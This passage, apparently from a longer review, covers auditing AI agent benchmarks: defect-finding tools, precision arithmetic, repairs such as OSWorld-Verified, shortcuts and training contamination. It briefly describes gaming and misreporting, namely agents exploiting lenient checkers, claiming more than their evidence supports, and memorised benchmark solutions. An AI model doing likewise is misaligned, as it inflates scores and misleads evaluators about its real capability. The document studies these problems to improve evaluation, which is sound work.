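### What BenchGuard found and missed

ScienceAgentBench had already been through several rounds of review, involving nine subject experts. Tu and colleagues still found 12 defects, all of which the benchmark's authors confirmed. Tu's team then counted how many of the 12 each model identified exactly.

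| Model | Found from the files | Found with an agent's program as well | Cost of the files-only audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 8 | $0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | $3.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 | $2.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 | $6.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 | $9.50 |
| All five combined | 11 | 12 | $22.72 |

These results probably overstate recall because the 12 defects came from BenchGuard's own audits, which exclude any defect that BenchGuard always misses.

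BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, is a fairer test. Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, correcting 24 problems. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 of these problems (54%), and the five models together found 20 (83%). The whole audit cost $14.38.

Combining the models also produced many false alarms. They reported 383 findings on the 50 tasks, and 272 of these did not match any expert correction, even partly. Tu and colleagues sorted through the unmatched findings in under an hour and judged that 24, from five tasks, described serious contradictions. In one of these tasks, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models flagged this, although the experts had not corrected it. The other 248 findings, about 65% of the total, were mostly general criticisms of the checker, objections to defensible scientific choices, or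 requests for information that the agent already had.

Counting only problems that at least three models identified would leave fewer findings to review, but it would reduce the number of real problems found from 20 to 11.

Seeing an agent's attempt did not always help a model find broken tasks. For BIXBench, Tu and colleagues added short summaries of attempts instead of full programs. With these summaries, Gemini 3.0 Flash found 16 problems instead of 11, but Claude Opus 4.6 found 8 instead of 13.

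BenchGuard also checked 200 tasks from ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild existing programs. It reported 114 likely defects in 45 tasks. The maintainers confirmed some of the defects but have not published a final count.

### Auditing files and attempts

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* presents Auto Benchmark Audit, a system that uses a coding agent that can open files and run commands. The agent considers whether at least three of five competent developers, given only the instruction, would write a solution that passes the tests. Using files alone, it found major defects in 25.7% of the tasks it examined, at an average cost of about $0.60 per task.

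The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 independently proposed fixes for 21 relevant defects. When it had access to agents' attempts, the system identified 14 of these exactly (67%) and three more partly. Reviewers also checked 56 of the major defects that the system had reported across 12 benchmarks using files alone. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%.

Recall may be much lower when an audit uses only the files. On SWE-bench Verified, the files-only audit flagged 57 of the 500 problems, 21 of them as major, while OpenAI's engineers found serious defects in 82. Even if all 57 flagged problems were among those 82, the audit would have found only about 70% of them, or 26% counting only major flags.

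Dan and colleagues also found that records of agents' attempts reveal defects that the task files don't. Their files-only audit of SWE-bench Pro flagged 161 tasks. A language model that read the records of failed attempts by strong agents flagged 54, including 39 that the first audit had missed. In one task, the agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. Agents that followed the instruction returned `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No agent passed until the engineers changed the instruction to say that names should leave out `.app`. All five systems tested then passed.

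The engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks. The two audits also missed many defects, since a final review led to edits on another 340 tasks. Most of these edits only changed grading files, but 116 changed the instruction, often by adding a requirement that the tests already enforced.

### Having coding agents read the logs

*SentinelBench* used a simpler method alongside its developers' own checks. The developers repeatedly ran their baseline agents on all 100 tasks and had Claude Code, a coding agent, search the logs for failures caused by the task or environment.

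In one task, the agent had to alert the user to any message about failures in a site's payment system. Some background messages mentioned problems with the checkout page, which might or might not have been caused by a payment failure. The developers replaced these messages. They also repaired a replica of an academic search site that displayed incorrectly when a search found nothing. They stopped when further runs revealed few or no new problems.

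This method needs no reference solution, and developers usually already have logs from testing their benchmark. But it finds only the problems the baseline agents encounter. The developers acknowledge that the remaining errors are most likely on paths these agents didn't take. They don't report how many defects Claude Code found or how many of its suggestions were wrong, so the method's recall and precision are unknown.

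*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* applied a similar method to passes as well as failures, using a language model to judge whether each of the checker's verdicts was right. Reviewers repaired or dropped the defective tasks, ran the agents again and repeated the audit until the set of tasks stopped changing. The final benchmark has 82 of the 100 candidate tasks.

### Confirming a defect by running code

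An auditor can test whether a checker is too strict by giving it a valid solution that differs from the reference. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies this method to 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks used for training. When Claude or GPT models flagged a test as possibly too strict, a coding agent wrote a solution that followed the instruction but differed from the reference in the relevant detail, then ran the tests on it.

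If the tests reject the solution, they clearly require that detail, but the language models still had to judge whether the alternative was reasonable. The Claude and GPT models reviewed and debated each other's solutions on 374 tasks, mostly because they had disagreed or were unsure. This cleared 171 tasks. In the end, the audit considered the tests too strict on 1,091 tasks (48%), and both groups of models agreed on 963 of these.

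The same approach can find checkers that are too lenient. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested existing checkers with attempts expected to be right or wrong. For SWE-bench Verified, these were the reference solution, an empty solution and the reference solution with one of its added lines removed. The checker should accept the reference solution and reject the empty one. People reviewed unexpected verdicts, since a solution may still be correct without the missing line.

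### Tools that don't do what they promise

In many benchmarks, agents act through tools, such as a function that cancels a booking. BenchGuard has no defect category for a tool that reports success without doing what it is supposed to do. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) looked for such defects in 34 tools meant to change something.

One audit turned each tool's description into conditions that a program can check. For example, the description of a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line requires the line to be active. The program started a fresh environment, recorded its state, called the tool on a suspended line and recorded the state again. The tool should have returned an error and changed nothing, but it added 40 GB and billed the customer $80 because someone had disabled the check in the code. People or language models can write the conditions,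 but a person has to confirm each defect in the source code.

| Benchmark | Tools checked | Defects confirmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 3 | 1 | Reports that it changed a patient's record but saves nothing |
| τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench | 19 | 2 | Adds data to a suspended phone line |
| AgentDojo | 7 | 3 | Ignores the end time of a car rental |
| MM-ToolSandbox | 5 | 1 | Ignores the requested sorting order |

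MedAgentBench's makers deliberately left out the step that saves changes and explained this in their paper, but the agent still receives a message that its request was "executed successfully". The checker also relies on this message. The published success rates for tasks that require changing a record therefore measure whether agents sent the right request, not whether any record changed. An agent that checked the record afterward would find no change.

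The effect on τ²-bench scores is less clear, because none of the original reference paths trigger its two defects. Bellibatlu and colleagues altered the reference paths of 1,120 tasks so that each added data to a suspended line. The benchmark's checker passed all 1,120 with the faulty tool and failed all 1,120 with the repaired one. The defect can therefore change results, but the test doesn't show whether it has affected published scores. Auto Benchmark Audit reported no major defects in 114 of the benchmark's phone-service tasks, possibly because the original reference paths don't trigger either defect.

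Bellibatlu and colleagues later checked all 25 AgentDojo tools that change something and found that at least five did not match their descriptions. One tool left cancelled events in the calendar. This was the only defect their test program found in code nobody had already suspected. They had found most of the others by reading the code.

Their program detected only 11 of the 51 defects they planted in real tools. None of its 25 flags in the tests with planted defects were false alarms, but it flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like defects. They have reported their findings to the maintainers of three of the benchmarks, but don't cite any confirmation from them.

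### Why precision depends on the defect rate

The same auditor can be precise on one benchmark and mostly wrong on another. Let d be the share of tasks that are invalid, r the auditor's recall, and a its false-alarm rate, the share of sound tasks that it flags. Then:

precision = r·d / [r·d + a·(1 − d)]

Suppose an auditor finds 80% of invalid tasks and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The table shows the results for two benchmarks of 1,000 tasks each.

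| | 5% invalid | 47% invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid tasks flagged | 40 of 50 | 376 of 470 |
| Sound tasks flagged | 95 of 950 | 53 of 530 |
| Precision | 30% | 88% |
| Share of all tasks flagged | 13.5% | 42.9% |

The auditor is equally good in both cases, but the first benchmark has many more sound tasks for it to flag wrongly. If engineers need two hours to review each flagged task, they will spend almost seven hours per real defect on the first benchmark and just over two on the second.

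The share of flagged tasks is also a poor estimate of the defect rate. In this example, it is almost three times too high for the first benchmark and slightly too low for the second. An auditor with known error rates can correct it:

d = (share flagged − a) / (r − a)

For the first benchmark, this gives (13.5% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 5%. Audits often don't report the false-alarm rate. For ScienceAgentBench, for example, Tu and colleagues report the number of findings for the 12 defective tasks but not for the other 90.

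### Changes to live websites

A model that reads only files can't detect whether a live website has changed. It could flag the Austin flight task as outdated because April 29th 2023 has passed, but it couldn't detect from the task's files that an airline had removed a feature or started to block automated browsers. Tu and colleagues left web benchmarks for future work.

A file audit can identify tasks that depend on outside websites. For example, Auto Benchmark Audit flagged a Terminal-Bench task that relied on a YouTube video. But someone still has to visit the site or replay the recorded steps to find out whether such a task works.

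Recorded attempts provide more evidence. The language models that Dong and colleagues used could see screenshots, which may show a CAPTCHA or an error page. But these screenshots show the website only as it was during the attempt.

### Misreadings that models share

A language model may miss an ambiguity because it interprets the instruction the same way as whoever wrote it. This is a particular risk for SentinelBench, because Claude Opus 4.6 generated its tasks and also helped read the logs. The baseline agents used GPT and Qwen models, which could reveal other interpretations, but Claude still had to recognise those interpretations as reasonable.

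If the agent and the auditor misread a clear instruction in the same way, the auditor may make the opposite mistake and attribute the agent's error to the checker.

Using models from several developers reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. All five models that Tu and colleagues tested missed the same problem in BIXBench, an unclear definition of "frequency ratio". Models trained on similar text can share assumptions, so agreement between Claude and GPT on the SWE-Gym tasks is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviewers.

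### Hard tasks flagged as broken

False alarms distort scores most when they fall on difficult tasks. Suppose an agent solves 70% of the sound tasks in the benchmark above, where 5% of tasks are invalid, and fails every invalid one, so it scores 66.5%. If the auditor's 95 false alarms are unrelated to difficulty, removing every flagged task raises the score to about 69%, close to the correct 70%. But if the agent fails all 95 of those sound tasks, removing them along with the other flagged tasks raises its score to 77%. That is almost seven points too high, while the original score was 3.5 points too low.

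To prevent this, the instructions for Auto Benchmark Audit tell the model not to flag a task that is clear but difficult. A detailed flag can still be wrong. In one task, an agent has to find sources, preferably official ones, for information about AI models. The system reported a major defect because the stored answer for one model linked to a personal copy of its code. It cited the relevant lines, but the human reviewer disagreed.

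Removing the tasks that Auto Benchmark Audit flagged raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by about ten points. Some of this increase could come from removing hard but sound tasks. The system flagged some tasks that agents had passed, but it could still be biased towards flagging hard ones. Its developers warn that people could inflate scores by choosing which flagged tasks to exclude. They published the evidence for every flag so that others can dispute it.

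## Deciding whether to reuse, repair or retire an older benchmark

Anyone who wants to build on an older benchmark can audit its tasks first or take them as they are. The argument for auditing first has four premises:

1. Many of the older tasks are invalid.
2. Invalid tasks distort the scores that people rely on.
3. Auditors can find the invalid tasks at an acceptable cost.
4. The tasks that survive the audit still measure what the benchmark's makers intended.

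If all four hold, nobody should reuse an older benchmark without an audit. If the surviving tasks measure something different from the original set, an audit is still worthwhile, but it produces a new benchmark whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

### Whether the defect rates apply

The 47% that Xue and colleagues found for Mind2Web applies to tasks moved to the live web. Mind2Web's own saved pages don't change, so the tasks still fit them. A researcher who tests agents on those pages would needlessly reject many tasks by auditing them against today's websites.

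This objection is correct, but it only justifies using saved pages to test whether a model can predict the next recorded action. Xue and colleagues point out that an agent on saved pages can't explore and has to follow the recorded path. The ranking of agents can also reverse on the live web, as it did in the 40-task comparison by Pan and colleagues. Results on saved pages are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would complete the same tasks on the web today.

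Defect rates vary too much between benchmarks to apply one benchmark's rate to another. A small pilot can show whether a full audit is necessary. If a reviewer attempts 30 randomly chosen tasks and finds no defects, the true rate is probably below 10%, because at a rate of 10% a sample of 30 would have no defects only about 4% of the time. If ten of the 30 are defective, the benchmark needs a full audit.

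### When rankings survive

Many people use a benchmark only to compare agents, and it can rank them correctly even when every score is wrong. *WebHarbor* provides some evidence for this. It compared four agents on live WebVoyager and on local copies of the same websites. All four scored higher on the copies, by 4.4 to 18.8 percentage points, but their ranking was the same.

With only four agents, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in 24. The gaps between agents also changed. GPT-5.1 was 10.5 points behind the largest Qwen model on the live sites but 1.7 points behind on the copies. Someone deciding whether the better agent was worth a higher price could reach opposite conclusions from the two results.

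Another self-hosted version of WebVoyager changed the ranking of agents. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended WebHarbor's copies, tested agents on all 643 tasks, and compared the results with the scores that developers of five agents had published for the live websites.

| Agent | Live score (rank) | Self-hosted score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Fara1.5-4B | 80.8% (1) | 68.0% (1) |
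| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2% (2) | 46.8% (3) |
| MolmoWeb-4B | 75.2% (3) | 42.6% (4) |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 74.1% (4) | 47.1% (2) |
| Fara-7B | 73.5% (5) | 40.4% (5) |

Eight of the ten pairs kept their order, and one of the two reversals comes from a difference of about two tasks. A larger reversal appears between OpenWebRL-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, the model its developers started from. Training, which included practice on live websites, raised the live score from 52.6% to 74.1%, but on the self-hosted version the trained agent scored 47.1% and the original model 49.6%.

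The checkers probably explain much of this. According to *Mage-VL-Cowork*, the usual live checker looks only at the final screenshot and is instructed to accept the agent's text as true. It therefore passes agents that answer from a search result, skip a required filter or never submit a form. The self-hosted checker verifies which pages the agent visited, whether its answer meets every condition, and what changed in the website's database. OpenWebRL-4B may have gained more than other agents from a lenient checker because its training rewarded final answers that a language model accepted. But the self-hosted copies may also differ from the real websites in ways that affect some agents more than others.

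The share of invalid tasks determines how easily a ranking can reverse. Suppose agent A solves D percentage points more of the valid tasks than agent B, and v is the share of valid tasks. B overtakes A if it passes invalid tasks more often than A by more than:

D × v / (1 − v)

If agent A leads agent B by two points on the valid tasks and 5% of all tasks are invalid, B would have to pass the invalid tasks 38 points more often than A to tie overall. If 47% are invalid, B would need only 2.3 points, which an agent could easily gain by reporting its failures more persuasively. Rankings are therefore fairly reliable when few tasks are invalid, but not when almost half are.

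Some decisions also depend on absolute scores. OpenAI tracks and forecasts progress in software engineering as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. If defective tests make progress seem to stall, the forecast can be wrong even when the benchmark correctly identifies the best model.

### The cost of an audit compared with new tasks

An audit might cost more than writing new tasks. If reviewing a task takes a hours and a share d of the tasks is invalid, each usable task costs:

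a / (1 − d)

If 47% of the tasks are invalid and nobody repairs them, auditing takes less time per valid task than writing new tasks, as long as reviewing a task takes less than 53% of the time needed to write one.

*Back to Basics* allows a rough estimate of how long a task takes to write. Six annotators produced 369 tasks with recorded demonstrations for a new benchmark in three months. If they worked eight hours a week, as they did when building its websites, each task took about 1.7 hours. At that rate, an audit would save time if each review took less than about 54 minutes. That should usually be enough to attempt a web task with seven or eight steps and look for another way to complete it. Software tasks take longer to review, but also longer to write.

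### Which tasks survive

The weakest assumption behind reusing only the surviving tasks is that they measure the same thing as the full benchmark. Longer tasks have more steps that can break. If each recorded step independently has a 5% chance of breaking, the recorded path of a four-step task has an 81% chance of still working, compared with 54% for a 12-step task. Booking tasks with fixed dates expire sooner than questions about facts, and travel and shopping sites block automated browsers more often than software sites do. The surviving tasks may therefore be shorter, simpler and on more stable websites than the original set.

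Mind2Web-Live shows no sign of a bias towards short tasks. Its tasks average 8.4 recorded steps, compared with 7.3 in the original Mind2Web, although annotators recorded the paths again on newer versions of the sites, which may have changed the step counts. But Pan and colleagues left out every task with a time-sensitive description, so the benchmark lacks many ordinary booking tasks.

Removing broken tasks can change an agent's score even when the agent and the remaining tasks stay the same. Suppose a benchmark has 50 booking tasks and 50 factual questions, and an agent solves 40% of the bookings and 80% of the questions. It would score 60% if every task worked. If auditors remove 30 bookings and 10 questions, its score on the remaining 60 tasks is 66.7%.

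Evaluators can correct for this by calculating a success rate for each kind of task and weighting each rate by that kind's share of the original benchmark. In the example, this restores the 60%. The correction works only if the 20 surviving bookings are about as hard as the 30 lost ones, which nobody can test once the lost ones no longer work. It also fails if every task of one kind disappears.

### Six remedies

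The right remedy depends on what is wrong with a task, and each affects comparisons with past scores differently.

| Remedy | Suitable when | Comparison with past scores |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the task | Nobody can complete it any more | Possible if developers published results for each task |
| Reword it | The instruction is ambiguous or has an old date | Uncertain, because the new wording may be easier or harder |
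| Replace it | The task is dead but the website still works | Possible on the tasks that did not change |
| Fix only the checker | The instruction is sound but the grading is wrong | Possible if evaluators can grade the old attempts again |
| Self-host the website | The site keeps changing or blocks agents | Rankings may survive, but scores usually change |
| Retire the benchmark | Defects are widespread, or models have seen the solutions | None |

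Akkil and colleagues recommend that maintainers formally remove dead tasks and recalculate earlier scores. To do this, maintainers need to know which tasks each agent passed; otherwise they can only calculate a range for the new score. If an agent passed 514 of 643 tasks (80%) and the maintainers remove 48, its score on the other 595 could be from 78.3% to 86.4%.

Removing an expired task discards the valid results of agents that passed it while it still worked. It also shrinks the benchmark. If 12.3% of the remaining tasks expire each year, a benchmark of 300 tasks has about 156 left after five years, and the standard error of a score near 50% grows from 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points. Removing expired tasks also requires an active maintainer, which WebVoyager lacks, according to Akkil and colleagues.

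*Online-Mind2Web* replaces tasks instead. Each new task is meant to use the same website and have a similar reference length, which is the number of steps a human annotator needs. This keeps the benchmark the same size and roughly preserves its mix of sites. But two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, for example if only one requires dragging a slider.

In their largest update, the maintainers added a date to the identifiers of the replaced tasks so that evaluators could tell the versions apart. According to the update log, 251 of the 300 tasks never changed, so evaluators can still use those to compare agents tested in different years. The maintainers could check whether the replacements are as hard as the originals by running an older agent on the new tasks and comparing the result with its original score.

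Fixing only the checker leaves the agent's task unchanged, so evaluators who saved complete records can regrade old attempts. The scores can still change a great deal, since the old checker may have rejected many correct attempts or accepted many wrong ones. Screenshots are enough for some checks, but if the checker inspects a file, evaluators need to have saved that file.

Self-hosting takes the most work at the start. *WebHarbor* needed 57 contributors and about five months for 153 websites. Each site went through two or three rounds of review of one or two hours each, which adds up to roughly 300 to 900 hours across all the sites. Much of this work was necessary, because in a pilot with 26 sites built by coding agents, 13 had visual defects, such as images that did not match their descriptions, and 14 had features that were broken or too shallow.

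The finished copies still simplify interactive maps and information that updates in real time. They seem realistic enough for training, since a small model trained only on the copies scored 81.2% on live WebVoyager, whose sites it had not practised on. But a score from self-hosted copies is comparable only with other scores from the same copies. Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, scored 52.6% on the live sites, 62.8% in *WebHarbor* and 49.6% in *Mage-VL-Cowork*.

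Retiring a benchmark ends its record of progress, and the replacement may be no better. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The company's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

### The repair of OSWorld

The 2025 repair of OSWorld combined most of these remedies. XLANG Lab had spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing the benchmark in April 2024, and hundreds more on maintenance afterwards. Even so, the lab collected about 300 reports of problems from organisations including Moonshot AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Simular. About ten people spent roughly two months checking the reports and making repairs. The repaired benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, was released in July 2025.

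If all ten people had worked full-time, the repair would have taken about 3,500 hours, or almost 12 hours per report. The real figure is probably lower, because many were students and the project also moved the benchmark to cloud computers. The move let evaluators run up to 50 attempts at once and cut the time for a full test from over ten hours to minutes.

| Problem | Repairs |
|---|---|
| Websites had changed | Checkers compare page addresses instead of page code, and tasks likely to change carry a warning label |
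| Websites blocked agents | Agents connect through proxies or a fixed address, or use an equivalent site |
| Dates and bookings had expired | Longer booking periods, new venues and better date calculations |
| Instructions were unclear | Exact file formats, paths, ranges and limits on which programs to use |
| Checkers were too strict | Several accepted results, tolerance for small differences in colour or formatting, and partial credit for some documents |
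| Programs or files were not ready | Setup waits for programs to load, missing fonts are installed, and files are on a more reliable host |

Problems with starting states are easy to miss when reading a task. One task asked the agent to copy a screenshot into a document "where my cursor is located". The setup program pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor was still loading, the cursor ended up in the wrong place, so the same agent could get different results on fast and slow computers. The benchmark's files were also stored on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked everyone's downloads when demand was high.

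XLANG Lab changed checkers instead of instructions wherever possible when it revised its benchmark. Old and new scores are still only partly comparable, and the lab asks people who use the new version to compare their results with other results from that version. It also reran many existing agents, which gave developers a new baseline.

The lab had received few reports of broken tasks for a long time because evaluators could fix their own copies immediately, while reporting a problem took extra work and brought them no benefit. Keeping a repair private can even be an advantage, since competitors keep losing points on the broken task. Evaluators ended up with different versions of the benchmark, and some changed tasks to get higher scores.

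XLANG Lab responded by publishing a log of its repairs and a leaderboard of verified results. To appear on the leaderboard, developers must let the lab run their agent or, if they belong to a trusted institution, share records of its attempts. The leaderboard gives developers a reason to use the same version of the benchmark. After the repairs, a review by Epoch AI still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. The lab advises other benchmark makers to monitor tasks continuously, build more simulated websites and set aside much more time for maintenance.

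### Repairing a few tasks at a time

Pan and colleagues repair Mind2Web-Live gradually. They made 18 repairs in three months, and at that rate they would repair 72 of its 542 tasks a year. Each repair took about half the work of an original annotation, so a year of repairs would take as much work as annotating 36 new tasks, or less than 7% of the original effort.

This is far less work than the OSWorld repair, but the two projects dealt with different problems. Pan and colleagues used their replay tool to look for changes in tasks they had recently checked. The OSWorld team also had to correct ambiguous instructions and overly strict checkers, many of them present from the start. Replaying a known path would not reveal that the checker rejects another correct one. Maintainers can keep up with changing websites with little effort by replaying tasks regularly, but they also need reports from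 people whose agents solve the tasks in unexpected ways.

### Shortcuts in valid tasks

An audit can confirm that a task is clear and possible without showing that it tests the intended skill. Xue and colleagues built a simple search agent that could not use menus, filters or forms on the websites, yet it solved 51% of their sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks with one Google query per task.

The same agent solved 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. It solved almost 50% of easy tasks (those that take a person up to five steps), 18% of tasks with six to ten steps, and 3% of longer ones. Short tasks are therefore more likely to have shortcuts, so an audit that mostly removes long tasks could make a benchmark worse at testing navigation.

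Shortcuts also change what a high score means. If an agent scores 87% on WebVoyager and solves every task that the search agent can, its success rate on the other 49% of tasks is only about 73%. We can't tell from the score alone whether the agent took the shortcuts. In their main experiment, Xue and colleagues started agents on the right website and told them not to use Google.

Auditors could add a similar test by giving every task to a bare search agent and to a language model without a browser. They do not need to delete the tasks that either one solves, because a sensible person would often do a quick search too. But they should report the scores on those tasks separately.

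Agents can also reach the right page without gathering the evidence for their answer. In *EVIDENT* (2026), people marked the visual evidence that 45 Online-Mind2Web tasks require. The tested agents saw all of it in 41.3% of cases, and in 34.8% they also gave a final answer that stayed within what it showed. About one in six answers from agents that had seen all the evidence therefore claimed more than it supported. Replacing the tasks would not solve this, because the problem is in what the checker tests.

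### Tasks that models saw in training

A task can also lose its value because a model has learned the solution. The problems in SWE-bench come from public software projects, and many model developers train on the code and release notes of these projects. An audit that examines only a task's instruction, environment and tests will not detect this, because all three may be sound.

OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about the problems in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 knew the solutions and had 15 turns to try different prompts. One language model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much. People reviewed the strongest cases that OpenAI published.

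Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identifier. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the description.

OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model remembered, so the test doesn't show how much exposure raised scores. Recalling a fix in response to targeted questions is also different from using it during a normal attempt. But OpenAI found signs that models were more likely to pass problems they had seen. Unfair tests lower scores and exposure raises them, so a benchmark with both flaws can produce scores that look plausible.

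Fixing the checker or clarifying the wording doesn't help if a model has already learned the solution from its training data. Evaluators then need new tasks, ideally ones that never appear in public. OpenAI recommends password protection for published benchmarks, filters that keep marked test material out of training data, and privately written tasks. However, outsiders can't audit private tasks.

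### What an audit report should contain

Other researchers can reuse the result of an audit only if they know how the auditors reached it. A report should therefore give:

- The sample: which version of the benchmark the auditors used, how they chose the tasks, and which ones they excluded beforehand. Leaving out dated tasks, for example, can lower the audit rate considerably.
- The date of each attempt. The publication date is too imprecise for live websites. *RMSWeb* ran all its own models in the same period because scores drift as sites change.
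- The location, network, browser and account. When Pan and colleagues ran a GPT-3.5 agent with the same system and browser from three countries, it completed 16.5% of tasks from the United States, 8.7% from the United Kingdom and 21.2% from Singapore.
- The definition of each defect, with separate counts. An outdated reference path should not be in the same total as an impossible task, and the report should explain how it counts tasks with several defects.
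- The reviewers: how many examined each task, what they knew about the subject, whether they had seen the reference path, and how they settled disagreements.
- Their agreement before any discussion, corrected for chance, and the exact question they were answering.
- The task list, with an identifier, verdict and reason for every task examined, including the sound ones. Identifiers are enough for this, so auditors need not publish answers that could end up in training data.

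Without a list of the tasks that were kept, later evaluators can't tell whether they are using the same benchmark. *FocusMem* kept 598 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks after a single screening and used them for every agent it tested. *Back to Basics* kept 536. From these totals alone, the two sets could share anywhere from 491 to 536 tasks.
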